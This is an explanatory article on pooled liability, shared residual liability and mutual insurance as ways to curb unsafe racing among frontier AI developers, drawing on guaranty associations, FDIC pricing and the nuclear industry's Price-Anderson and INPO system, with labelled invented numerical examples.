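# Collective liability and shared safety commitments among AI developers

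## Why developers race, and what a collective scheme would change

Collective liability and shared safety commitments give rival AI developers a stake in how cautious the others are. Under collective, or pooled, liability, several developers pay for harm that one of them causes. Under a shared commitment, several developers promise the same safety conduct, and in stricter versions they accept penalties for breaking that promise. Both target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both aim to stop unsafe racing, which means cutting or delaying safety work to develop or release models faster than rivals.

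The theory behind these schemes predates the AI industry. In the 1980s economists explained why a company that cannot pay for a disaster takes too little care to avoid one, and social scientists have long studied how a group can produce an outcome that none of its members wanted. The group of AI developers is small. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, refers to a handful of companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

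### Why a developer that wants caution may still cut it

Testing a model takes time and money, and so does delaying a release until the tests come out well. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) wrote that market forces, liability law and regulation normally make companies accept such delays and expenses. They suggested that these three together explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They found all three weak in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, many victims of an accident would never have been customers, and little regulation had been written for AI. California and New York have since passed statutes that require safety protocols from frontier developers, but Ramakrishnan still calls pre-release regulation "anemic".

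Competition weakens these incentives further. If one developer shortens its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to shorten their testing too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes defecting is in its own interest. Cooperating, in their sense, only means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work while still competing on everything else.

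Much harmful competition does not fit this description. A price war is a collective action problem for the sellers, but the public gains from it. Pollution that hurts only the neighbours is an externality, a cost that the polluters do not bear, and they may be content with it. A safety race is a trap for developers only if it leaves them worse off. If it does, they have a reason to help end it, even at some expense to themselves.

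Some developers describe their position as a trap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, cites a "collective action problem" as the reason for separating what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, calling for coordination to slow the race. Such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic's also gives it an excuse for withdrawing a promise. The company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

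### Liability that stops at bankruptcy

Damages should correct the incentive if a developer can pay for all the harm it causes, because it then has every reason to prevent that harm. A party that cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable is judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

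In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, and the accident causes a loss *L*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L* instead minimises *x + p(x)y*. Each dollar of care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little. An injurer whose assets are below a certain level takes no care.

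The same cap distorts the decision whether to engage in a risky activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than $100 million. It also has little reason to insure. A person with $30,000 in assets who bought full cover for $100,000 would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that the judgment-proof effect occurs in practice.

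A frontier developer could cause far more damage than it can pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites two past disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125bn of damage, and one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. No AI company is likely to be able to pay an amount on the scale of the pandemic's cost. When a developer cannot pay for the harm it causes, it has too little incentive to prevent that harm, and its victims go uncompensated. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Even if it must pay for harm regardless of fault, it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release, because either accident would bankrupt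 it.

### An invented example: five developers

The figures in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates. Five identical developers can each pay at most $100bn in damages. A catastrophe causes $400bn of harm. Cutting safety earns a developer $3bn a year and adds one percentage point to its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. Courts always identify the developer responsible and hold it liable whether or not it was at fault. Each developer cares only about its expected profit.

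| Yearly effect of one developer cutting safety | On the developer | On society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from speed | +$3bn | +$3bn at most |
| Added expected harm | −$1bn (1% of $100bn) | −$4bn (1% of $400bn) |
| Net | +$2bn | −$1bn or worse |

So the developer cuts its safety work. If it could pay for all the harm it might cause, it would face the full $4bn and would not cut. Cutting stops being worthwhile once the developer has $300bn of assets, because 1% of that equals the $3bn it gains by cutting. If all five developers cut, they add $20bn a year in expected harm and can expect to pay $5bn of it.

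A negligence rule might help. A developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing, so care could eliminate its liability as well as reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Shavell and Ramakrishnan both argue that negligence gives better incentives near insolvency for this reason. In the example, the rule works only if a careful developer would still have more than a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, because escaping liability for that remaining risk must be worth at least $2bn to outweigh what cutting care brings in. Courts must also be able to tell careful development from careless development.

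As it stands, the example shows an externality but not a trap, because no developer loses anything when another cuts back on safety. It becomes a trap if the $3bn is business taken from the four rivals, $0.75bn from each. A developer that cuts back alone still comes out $2bn ahead. But if all five cut back, the gains and losses of business cancel out, and each developer is left with an extra $1bn of expected liability.

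### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out the developer's choice as a table of payoffs. With the invented numbers, and with the $3bn taken from rivals, it looks like this:

| | The others stay careful | The others cut |
|---|---|---|
| This developer stays careful | *a* = 0 | *b* = −$3bn |
| This developer cuts | *c* = +$2bn | *d* = −$1bn |

Let *p* be the probability that this developer assigns to the others staying careful. It does better by staying careful itself if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Each term gives one of the five factors that make cooperation more likely:

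- High trust: a higher *p*.
- Shared upside: a higher *a*, the value of everyone being careful.
- Low exposure: a less painful *b*, the result of being careful while others are not.
- Low advantage: a lower *c*, the prize for cutting while others are careful.
- Shared downside: a lower *d*, the value of a race in which everyone cuts.

With these numbers, cutting is worth $2bn more than care whether or not the others are careful, so trust alone, whatever the value of *p*, can't change the decision. The payoffs have to change first. A scheme that cost a developer that cuts at least a further $2bn a year, in expectation, would lower both *c* and *d* and remove the reason to cut. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that liability and regulation mainly reduce the advantage of defecting and make a race worse for everyone in it.

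The analysis rests on three explicit assumptions. The first is that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, although latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. (In the example, the race would end without any scheme if the gain from speed were below $1bn.) The second is that safety is all or nothing, when companies choose among many degrees of it and may cut it without realising. The third is that the developers play a single round. This is, if anything, too pessimistic, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward good conduct and retaliate against bad. Very rapid progress would weaken that effect by bringing the race closer to a single round.

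Another difficulty is that much of the benefit of safety work goes to those who did not fund it. Friedman gives the example of tools for detecting and constraining dangerous AI behaviour. Such tools are non-rival, meaning that one company's use leaves no less for others. They are also non-excludable in that rivals may easily copy a tool once it is released, so its inventor struggles to profit from it. Each developer is therefore tempted to free-ride, benefiting from others' safety work without contributing. Restraint presents the same problem, and in the race modelled in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), the most reckless competitor determines how much restraint everyone shows.

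### Two families of scheme and two kinds of penalty

Pooled liability changes who pays for a catastrophe. The clearest case is Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes damage beyond its ability to pay, or beyond some other threshold set in advance, all the other developers together cover the excess. In the example, the other four would cover the $300bn that the responsible developer cannot pay, so they would have a financial reason to care how it behaves. The familiar objection to such pools is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the loss.

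Several companies can be liable for the same harm without their liability being pooled in this sense. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, jointly and severally, so a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies. But the bill covers only developers in the "chain of development", such as the maker of a base model and a second developer that modified it. A rival that had nothing to do with the model would owe nothing. If each of the five hypothetical developers builds its own models from scratch, victims can still collect at most $100bn under such a law.

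Under shared safety commitments, developers agree on their conduct in advance, such as which tests to run or when to hold back a release, and a breach can bring a penalty even if nobody has been harmed. Friedman expects developers that share liability to negotiate safety agreements and outside audits with one another, since each would be paying for the others' mistakes.

Schemes in both families also differ in who bears the penalty. An individual penalty falls only on the developer shown to have breached a rule or caused harm, while a group penalty falls on every member, whoever was responsible. Shared residual liability works largely as a group penalty, though the responsible developer pays first. A shared commitment can use either kind, such as a fine for the company that skipped a test or the forfeit of every signatory's deposit. Individual penalties spare careful developers but depend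 on attribution, meaning proof of which developer's system or conduct caused the harm. Group penalties can work without that proof, but they also punish developers that did nothing wrong.

### What any scheme has to settle

Any such scheme must first specify which developers it binds. If four of the five developers stay careful and the fifth does not, the fifth collects its extra $3bn at the others' expense. One remedy is a participation threshold, under which the agreement takes effect only once a stated number of parties has joined.

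An outsider cannot verify a promise to "develop responsibly", and Askell and colleagues warn that without a clear agreement there may be no sharp line between keeping it and breaking it. Somebody must also check compliance, and developers may leave the monitoring and punishing to others, which the literature calls second-order free-riding. Giving the job to an outsider avoids some of that, provided the outsider can see enough of what developers are doing.

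Who pays for a catastrophe depends partly on how liability is shared and partly on whether the money is available when the catastrophe happens. In the example, a pool of all five developers could raise at most $500bn, and only by bankrupting all of them, including the careful ones.

The last question is why a developer would join voluntarily when it could gain more by staying out. In the version of the example where speed wins business from rivals, each of the five developers gains $1bn a year, compared with a race, if they all keep the agreement. A developer that stays out while the other four keep it gains $3bn.

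## Making rivals pay the damages a failed developer cannot

Shared residual liability would make the other four developers in the example pay the $300bn that the responsible one cannot. Friedman, who proposed the scheme in 2025 as a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, wants it to compensate victims and also expects it to lead developers to watch and pressure their rivals.

### From judgment to payment

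The scheme would work in five steps:

1. A court finds one developer liable for a catastrophe and sets the damages, here $400bn. Friedman calls this first-order liability and leaves the rules for it to the existing law.
2. The damages pass a trigger. In the simplest version, this happens when the responsible developer can pay no more.
3. The amount above the trigger, here $300bn, becomes the residual.
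4. A formula divides the residual among the other developers according to how risky each of them is.
5. Those developers pay their shares.

Friedman would estimate a developer's riskiness from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models (the values that training adjusts) and its revenue from AI products. Friedman's shorter account of the proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing power and revenue. A developer judged less risky would owe less when a rival fails, which should encourage developers to reduce their own risk.

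But these inputs measure a developer's size better than its care. If one of the five identical developers halved its safety testing, its share would grow only if its revenue did, because its computing power and parameter count would stay the same. A small, reckless developer would owe less than a large, careful one. The formula could include audit results or past incidents, but somebody would have to collect that information from companies that have a reason to look safe.

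### The insurance and banking models

Friedman modelled the scheme on state insurance guaranty associations. When an American insurer is liquidated, these associations take over most of its policyholders' claims and charge other insurers for the cost. According to Insurance Journal's *They’re involved with policyholders every day yet too few people know how* (2006), an association pays each claim up to the policy limit or a legal maximum, commonly $300,000, whichever is less.

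An insurer's share depends on how much insurance it sells, and state laws cap that share. NCIGF's *2024 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Association Acts* (2024), from the national organisation of these associations, puts the model law's cap at 2% of an insurer's premiums per year. Insurers can often get the money back. Alabama, Arizona and Arkansas, according to the same summary, let them deduct 20% of a payment each year from their premium tax. NAIC's *Property and Casualty Guaranty Association Laws* (2024), compiled by the association of state insurance regulators, describes rules in two states under which insurers recover the cost by charging customers more.

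A similar limit would leave the AI scheme with very little money. If each of the four rivals had revenue of $50bn a year, another invented figure, 2% of their combined revenue would be $4bn a year, and covering $300bn would take 75 years. Friedman's scheme needs much larger payments than the associations collect. If developers could pass the bill on to taxpayers, they would have less reason to watch each other.

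Guaranty associations also provide little evidence that sharing costs leads competitors to monitor each other. Their boards consist mostly of representatives of member insurers, yet NCIGF (2023) reports that most associations have no role in monitoring or policing insurers' solvency, which is the job of state regulators. An insurer that stands to lose 2% of its premiums, and may recover much of it, has little reason to investigate a competitor. The reason is far stronger for a developer that could lose $75bn, but the insurance model provides no evidence on whether its monitoring would succeed.

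Friedman's idea of charging riskier companies more draws on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks. The FDIC sets each bank's payments using formulas that combine several financial and risk measures. Banks pay regularly, whether or not another bank has failed, so a bank that takes more risk soon pays more. Under Friedman's proposal, developers would pay only after a rival had caused a catastrophe. The FDIC can also check its formulas against a long record of bank failures, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophes.

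A law would also have to say when to measure each developer's share. NCIGF distinguishes between rules that use an insurer's premiums from the year before the charge and rules that use those from the year before the insolvency. This choice could matter a great deal for AI developers, because years may pass between a model's release, the harm it causes and the final judgment, and a developer could sell its AI business in the meantime.

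### What the rivals would pay to prevent

With equal shares, each of the four rivals would owe $75bn after a catastrophe. A developer that cuts safety raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, which adds $0.75bn a year to each rival's expected costs, or $3bn for all four. The developer's own expected costs rise by $1bn, so the industry now bears the full $4bn of expected harm.

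However, the developer's own calculation still puts it $2bn a year ahead, so the scheme deters it only if its rivals act.

The rivals would have to shift the developer's incentives by at least $2bn a year. They could pay it to stay careful, withhold something it needs or hold it to a penalty it accepted earlier. Each of the four rivals would spend at most $0.75bn on this, so at least three would have to contribute. But each would rather let the others pay. If three split the $2bn, each spends about $0.67bn to avoid a loss of $0.75bn, while the fourth avoids the same loss and spends nothing.

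All five developers could avoid these payments by agreeing to stay careful. Suppose speed brings in new income and takes no business from rivals. Without the pool, each developer gains $2bn a year when all of them cut safety. With the pool, each gains $3bn from speed but expects to pay $1bn for its own catastrophes and $3bn for those of the other four, so it loses $1bn. Because the pool makes the developers cover losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders, they would all be better off if they all stayed careful, which gives them a reason to negotiate. Each would still gain $2bn by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so the agreement would need penalties.

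If speed only takes business from rivals, the pool worsens an existing trap by raising each developer's yearly loss from $1bn to $4bn when all of them cut safety.

The argument is stronger for safety research, where a developer can act alone. A developer that invented a tool that reduced each rival's yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save $3bn a year in expected residual payments, even if it gave the tool away. Without the pool, it would save nothing from its rivals' greater safety. Friedman therefore expects the pool to lead developers to create and share more of these tools.

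### When the rivals start paying

If the trigger is exhaustion, the rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has no more money. Guaranty associations likewise pay only once an insurer is insolvent. Friedman compares the developer's solvency to a deductible, the part of a loss that an insured person pays before the insurer pays anything.

Requiring a developer to exhaust its assets before rivals pay also means bankrupting it, and Friedman doubts that this is always wise. The failed developer may be best placed to prevent further harm, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety. Its staff and technology could also end up with less scrupulous companies, including foreign ones. He therefore considers having rivals pay instead once damages reach a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a designated authority decides they should. Another option is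 to keep the exhaustion requirement but allow exceptions.

The table applies each trigger to the $400bn catastrophe. The figures of $50bn and 80% are invented.

| Trigger | Responsible developer pays | Each rival pays | Developer's yearly gain from cutting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion of assets | $100bn | $75bn | $2bn |
| Fixed sum of $50bn | $50bn | $87.5bn | $2.5bn |
| 80% of what it can pay | $80bn | $80bn | $2.2bn |
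| Decision by an authority | $0 to $100bn | $75bn to $100bn | $2bn to $3bn |

A fixed sum is easy to apply because anyone can compare it with the judgment, and developers and insurers know in advance how much they may have to cover. But $50bn could bankrupt a small developer and barely hurt a large one. A percentage of the developer's value adjusts for size, but someone must then calculate that value just after a catastrophe, when the share price may have collapsed. An authority could rescue a developer whose survival matters, but a developer that expects a rescue has less to fear. Any trigger that makes rivals pay before the developer has exhausted its own resources raises the gain from cutting safety, because rivals take over part of what the developer would otherwise have paid.

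Friedman notes that commercial insurance for AI catastrophes, if it became available, would raise the level of damages above which rivals have to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses about $20bn as an amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of. In the example, $20bn of cover would reduce each rival's bill from $75bn to $70bn.

### Does the pool encourage recklessness?

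Friedman argues that an exhaustion trigger largely removes the moral hazard problem, and the example supports him. The developer that cuts safety expects to pay $1bn a year with or without the pool, so the pool gives it no further reason to cut. He adds that the present system also creates moral hazard, since the public already bears any damages a judgment-proof developer cannot pay.

For triggers below exhaustion, he suggests further safeguards, including the allocation formula, under which a safer developer owes less when others fail. Suppose the formula detected every safety cut and exempted every careful developer. If all four rivals cut safety, the exemption would save a careful developer $3bn a year, which is more than the $2bn it would gain by cutting too. If only one rival cut safety, the exemption would save at most $1bn. If none did, it would save nothing, counting only the risk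 that cutting adds. So the formula could give developers a reason to stop cutting safety when all their rivals are doing it, but it would do little to deter the first developer from cutting.

The rivals' payments could also be loans that the responsible developer must repay over time. With the $50bn trigger, having to repay the next $50bn would bring that developer's expected cost back to $1bn a year, provided it survived long enough to repay. Guaranty associations have a similar claim against failed insurers. *Paying for Policyholder Protection*, a presentation from IAIR, a professional body for people who wind up failed insurers, treats an association as a creditor of the insolvent company.

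Friedman's remaining safeguard is to restrict a developer's access to government grants and regulatory safe harbours, which protect companies from penalties if they follow certain rules, after it triggers the pool. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of losing these benefits, they would have to be worth $200bn to offset a gain of $2bn a year. They would also be worthless to a bankrupt developer.

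He even sees some use in whatever moral hazard remains, because developers that expect recklessness from their rivals have more reason to restrain them. The arithmetic supports this, since moving from exhaustion to the $50bn trigger raises a developer's gain from cutting safety by $0.5bn and its rivals' combined expected loss by the same amount. But the rivals need some power over the developer to restrain it.

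Insurers can influence how their customers manage risk. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they require safety standards, charge riskier customers more, audit customers and refuse claims from those who break the policy's terms. A rival under shared residual liability could not refuse to pay, even if the responsible developer had been grossly reckless. Friedman hopes that developers sharing liability would give each other similar powers by contract, through safety agreements or a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures.

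### A court must first find someone liable

Nobody owes residual damages unless a court has first held a developer liable. Friedman concedes that his scheme "loses its bite" if courts rarely do so.

In the example, let *q* be the chance that the victims of a catastrophe win their case. With an exhaustion trigger, a developer that cuts safety gains (3 − *q*) billion dollars a year, because it pays damages only if it loses. Its rivals together expect to lose 3*q* billion. Their loss exceeds its gain only if *q* is above 75%. At lower odds, even all four rivals together have no reason to spend what it would take to keep the developer careful.

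Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under American law. A victim must therefore normally show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Developers might also face product liability, which does not always require fault, but no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product.

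Negligence law also covers purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If an AI system shut down payment networks for a month without injuring anyone or damaging property, its developer could owe little in damages even if the losses were enormous.

The first lawsuits concern individual victims. Several accuse OpenAI of causing suicides through its chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a chatbot, and the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. A catastrophe would raise harder questions of proof, especially if a criminal had used the model. California law now at least prevents defendants from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

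Victims also have to find out what the developer did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy around safety measures and testing makes it hard to establish liability after an accident. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a model's obvious and serious malfunction, without further evidence of carelessness.

Pooling might make the evidence harder to get. A rival's engineers may be best able to see that the defendant skipped a standard test, but in the example each rival would owe $75bn if the victims proved it. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Shared residual liability would give them a similar reason to keep quiet about the risks of a competitor's models.

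New legislation could strengthen or weaken the pool. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm would remove the need to prove negligence when a frontier model causes, for example, at least 100 deaths or more than $1bn of property damage in a year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes that developers certified by a government-authorised private body be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. If that protection were complete, rivals would have no damages to share when customers misused a certified developer's model.

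A legal limit on damages could have the same effect. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) favours making developers liable regardless of fault, but only up to a cap. It argues that the cap would cause less moral hazard than it might appear to, since insolvency limits liability anyway. In the example, a $100bn cap would leave the responsible developer's payment unchanged, but it would also eliminate the $300bn residual that gives rivals a reason to care about that developer's safety.

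### How joint and several liability differs

Joint and several liability already makes one company pay for another's share of a harm. A defendant that has paid the victim in full can seek contribution from the others. If one of them is bankrupt, the loss falls on the solvent defendants rather than the victim.

The difference is that these defendants all helped cause the harm. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm, a developer that paid could recover money from others in the chain of development in proportion to how much each had contributed. The bill exempts independent companies that only use, distribute or host the AI model. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a separate model bill, would extend joint and several liability to distributors and companies that use the AI model, but only if the AI model was defective and their own conduct was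 a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

Such rules encourage companies to choose their partners carefully. If one of the five developers modified another's model and a court held both liable, victims could collect $200bn instead of $100bn, but the other three would have no new reason to watch those two.

A legislature could instead make all five jointly and severally liable for every catastrophe. Victims could then collect $100bn from the responsible developer and $100bn from each of three rivals. Those four companies would go bankrupt, while the fifth would pay nothing unless the others sought contribution from it. Fixed shares of $75bn each would leave all four rivals solvent. But if one rival had only $50bn, fixed shares would leave victims $25bn short, while joint and several liability would let them collect the shortfall from the others.

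### Harm that the pool cannot cover

The pool covers the shortfall for the first catastrophe's victims, but it makes the surviving developers more judgment-proof. After paying $75bn, each of the four rivals has $25bn left. If one of them causes another $400bn catastrophe before they have rebuilt their assets, the four can pay only $100bn between them. They also have less reason to prevent it. With only $25bn to lose, a developer that cuts safety expects to pay $0.25bn a year in damages instead of $1bn, so its gain from cutting rises from $2bn to $2.75bn.

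Developers might also fail at the same time. The sharing that Friedman wants to encourage creates this risk, because if developers all relied on the same flawed safety tool, several of their models could cause harm at once. Two simultaneous catastrophes of $400bn each would exhaust the pool's $500bn, bankrupt all five developers and leave $300bn unpaid.

Other disasters would exceed the pool by far more, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. The pool's $500bn is about 3% of the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

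In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay before any harm occurs. The government would promise to cover their damages and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on its risk. In the example, a fee that rose by $4bn a year when a developer cut safety would outweigh the $3bn gain, and no rival would have to act. Trout would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including those at the developers, and pay them in a way that is designed to reward honest and careful answers. The fee would deter developers from cutting safety only if the experts could tell which ones were doing it, a weakness it shares with Friedman's formula.

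A pool created by American law may also leave out foreign developers. Suppose one of the five is foreign and outside the pool. If it causes the catastrophe, nobody covers the unpaid $300bn. If one of the four members causes it, the other three owe $100bn each and go bankrupt.

The Future of Life Institute's bills would cover any frontier developer whose model harms a state's residents, wherever the company is based. But damages could be hard to collect from a company whose assets are abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars and institutions have paid too little attention to liability and compensation for AI harm that crosses borders. A government could require foreign developers to join the pool before they sell services in its market, but people could still download models that foreign developers had released openly. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic co-founder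 Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

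## Mutual insurance and the nuclear industry's precedent

Under shared residual liability, developers pay nothing until a rival has caused a catastrophe. An insurance pool can instead collect money every year and charge riskier members more, so a developer that cuts safety pays more before anyone is hurt. Operators of American nuclear plants make both kinds of payment, and several proposals for insuring AI developers borrow from their system.

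### Paying before or after an accident

Members of a pool can pay regular premiums into a fund, or they can owe retrospective premiums, which fall due only after one of them has an accident. Retrospective premiums let members keep their money in their businesses until victims need it, but by then some members may be unable to pay.

Suppose the five developers in the example own a mutual that covers the $300bn a responsible developer cannot pay. A developer that cuts safety adds 1% of $300bn, or $3bn a year, to the mutual's expected claims. If the mutual notices and raises that developer's premium by $3bn, the developer can expect to pay an extra $4bn a year, made up of the $3bn premium increase and $1bn in damages. That is more than the $3bn it gains by cutting safety, so it has a reason to stop.

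If the mutual can't tell who is cutting and divides the extra cost equally, the developer's premium rises by only $0.6bn, leaving it $1.4bn ahead. Cutting is no longer profitable once the developer's premium rises by at least $2bn, so the mutual must detect and charge for at least two-thirds of the added risk.

The fund would also grow slowly. Even if all five developers cut safety and each paid an extra $3bn a year, the mutual would need 20 years to collect $300bn from those payments. If a catastrophe came sooner, the mutual would have to demand more from its members or rely on reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

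A mutual has more reason than any one member to pay for safety research. LawAI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but earns nothing for protecting them, while an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood benefits from all of the added safety. In the example, a tool that lowered every developer's yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would save its inventor $1bn a year in expected damages and the mutual $15bn.

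### Price-Anderson, layer by layer

Utilities largely refused to build the first American nuclear plants without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited operators' liability and guaranteed the public some compensation within that limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators must accept all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also waive most of their legal defences, so victims avoid much of the argument over fault that people suing AI developers face.

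The money comes in layers. These are the sums in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which the regulator published in July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers, funded by yearly premiums | $500m per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The operators of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $15bn, or $158m per reactor |
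| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same operators | About $0.75bn, or $7.9m per reactor |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurance companies, sells the site policy. It describes the $500m as a lifetime limit for the site. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1m for this cover in 2025, roughly 0.2% of the limit.

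The first three layers total about $16.3bn, which is the limit of the industry's liability for an accident. An operator owes at most $24.7m per reactor in any year, so collecting the full retrospective premiums would take more than six years.

No accident has ever reached the second layer, so whether all the operators would pay their retrospective premiums remains untested. The most expensive accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71m in claims and legal costs, all of which site insurance covered. Adjusters quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the insurance pool later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

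Every reactor owes the same retrospective premium after an accident, including the one that caused it, so the premium does not depend on how careful an operator is. If the five developers split the cost of a $400bn catastrophe equally, each would owe $80bn. A developer that cut safety would then gain $2.2bn a year, slightly more than the $2bn it gains without a pool.

Congress added the retrospective layer in 1975. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout calls it "quite like shared residual liability", which makes it the closest thing to a real test of Friedman's prediction that companies liable for each other's disasters will start to police each other. Trout reports that the operators formed no mutual and no effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The evidence goes against Friedman, though four years is a short trial, and today's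 maximum of $158m per reactor is far less than the $75bn that each rival would owe in the example.

### The operators' mutual and its inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL sells the cover that operators need for damage and cleanup at their own sites, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public.

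A government rule gives these two bodies considerable power over operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06bn of on-site insurance at each reactor site, a rule it introduced after the accident. NEIL is currently the only company that provides this insurance, and it insures only members of INPO. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its only source of the required insurance.

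INPO's inspectors visit plants, grade them and recommend improvements, and NEIL uses the results to set premiums. American Nuclear Insurers sends its own engineers and uses their findings to calculate an "Engineering Rating Factor" that can add a surcharge to the base premium. But the average premium for a single reactor is $1.1m, so even doubling it would cost less than a large plant might lose from one day of lost output.

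INPO relies mostly on peer pressure. It normally keeps its findings private, but when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the regulator. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs as a result.

The operators had a strong reason to care about one another's conduct, because the public and regulators had turned against the whole industry after one company's accident. Joseph Rees titled his 1996 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

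### Did inspections prevent accidents?

Rees judged INPO very effective, and Trout also cites a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel in support of that view. It is harder to show that INPO itself reduced accidents. Every operator needs NEIL's insurance, and therefore INPO's approval, so there are no similar American plants outside the system to compare. Government regulation also became stricter after 1979. Trout adds that the threat of still more regulation helped keep self-regulation working. If so, the effects of INPO and government regulation can't be fully separated.

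Gudgel's data show that inspectors can measure safety. The ratings that American Nuclear Insurers gives to plants correlate with the regulator's reports and with INPO's safety index. So premiums plausibly track risk, but the correlations don't show that higher premiums made any plant safer.

The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000. With 95 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies an accident about every four years, while the government's implies one about every two centuries. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

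No accident since 1979 has brought claims as large as Three Mile Island's, which suggests that plants have become safer. INPO, the regulator and the lessons of the accident may all deserve some of the credit. Insurance alone was not enough to prevent the accident, because American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant when it melted down. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than investor-owned insurers, but the evidence is weak because the mutual arrived together with INPO and new rules, when the whole industry was frightened.

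Evidence from other industries on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. Trout finds that insurance appears to reduce catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but some studies find that it worsens small, frequent pollution. Some cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who hide damaging information, which lowers the insurers' costs without making anyone safer.

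### Trout's proposals for AI

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that offers insurance for AI systems and could profit from laws requiring such insurance. He wrote his 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, as an independent researcher. For his 2025 paper, he declares funding from two non-profit research groups and none from his employer.

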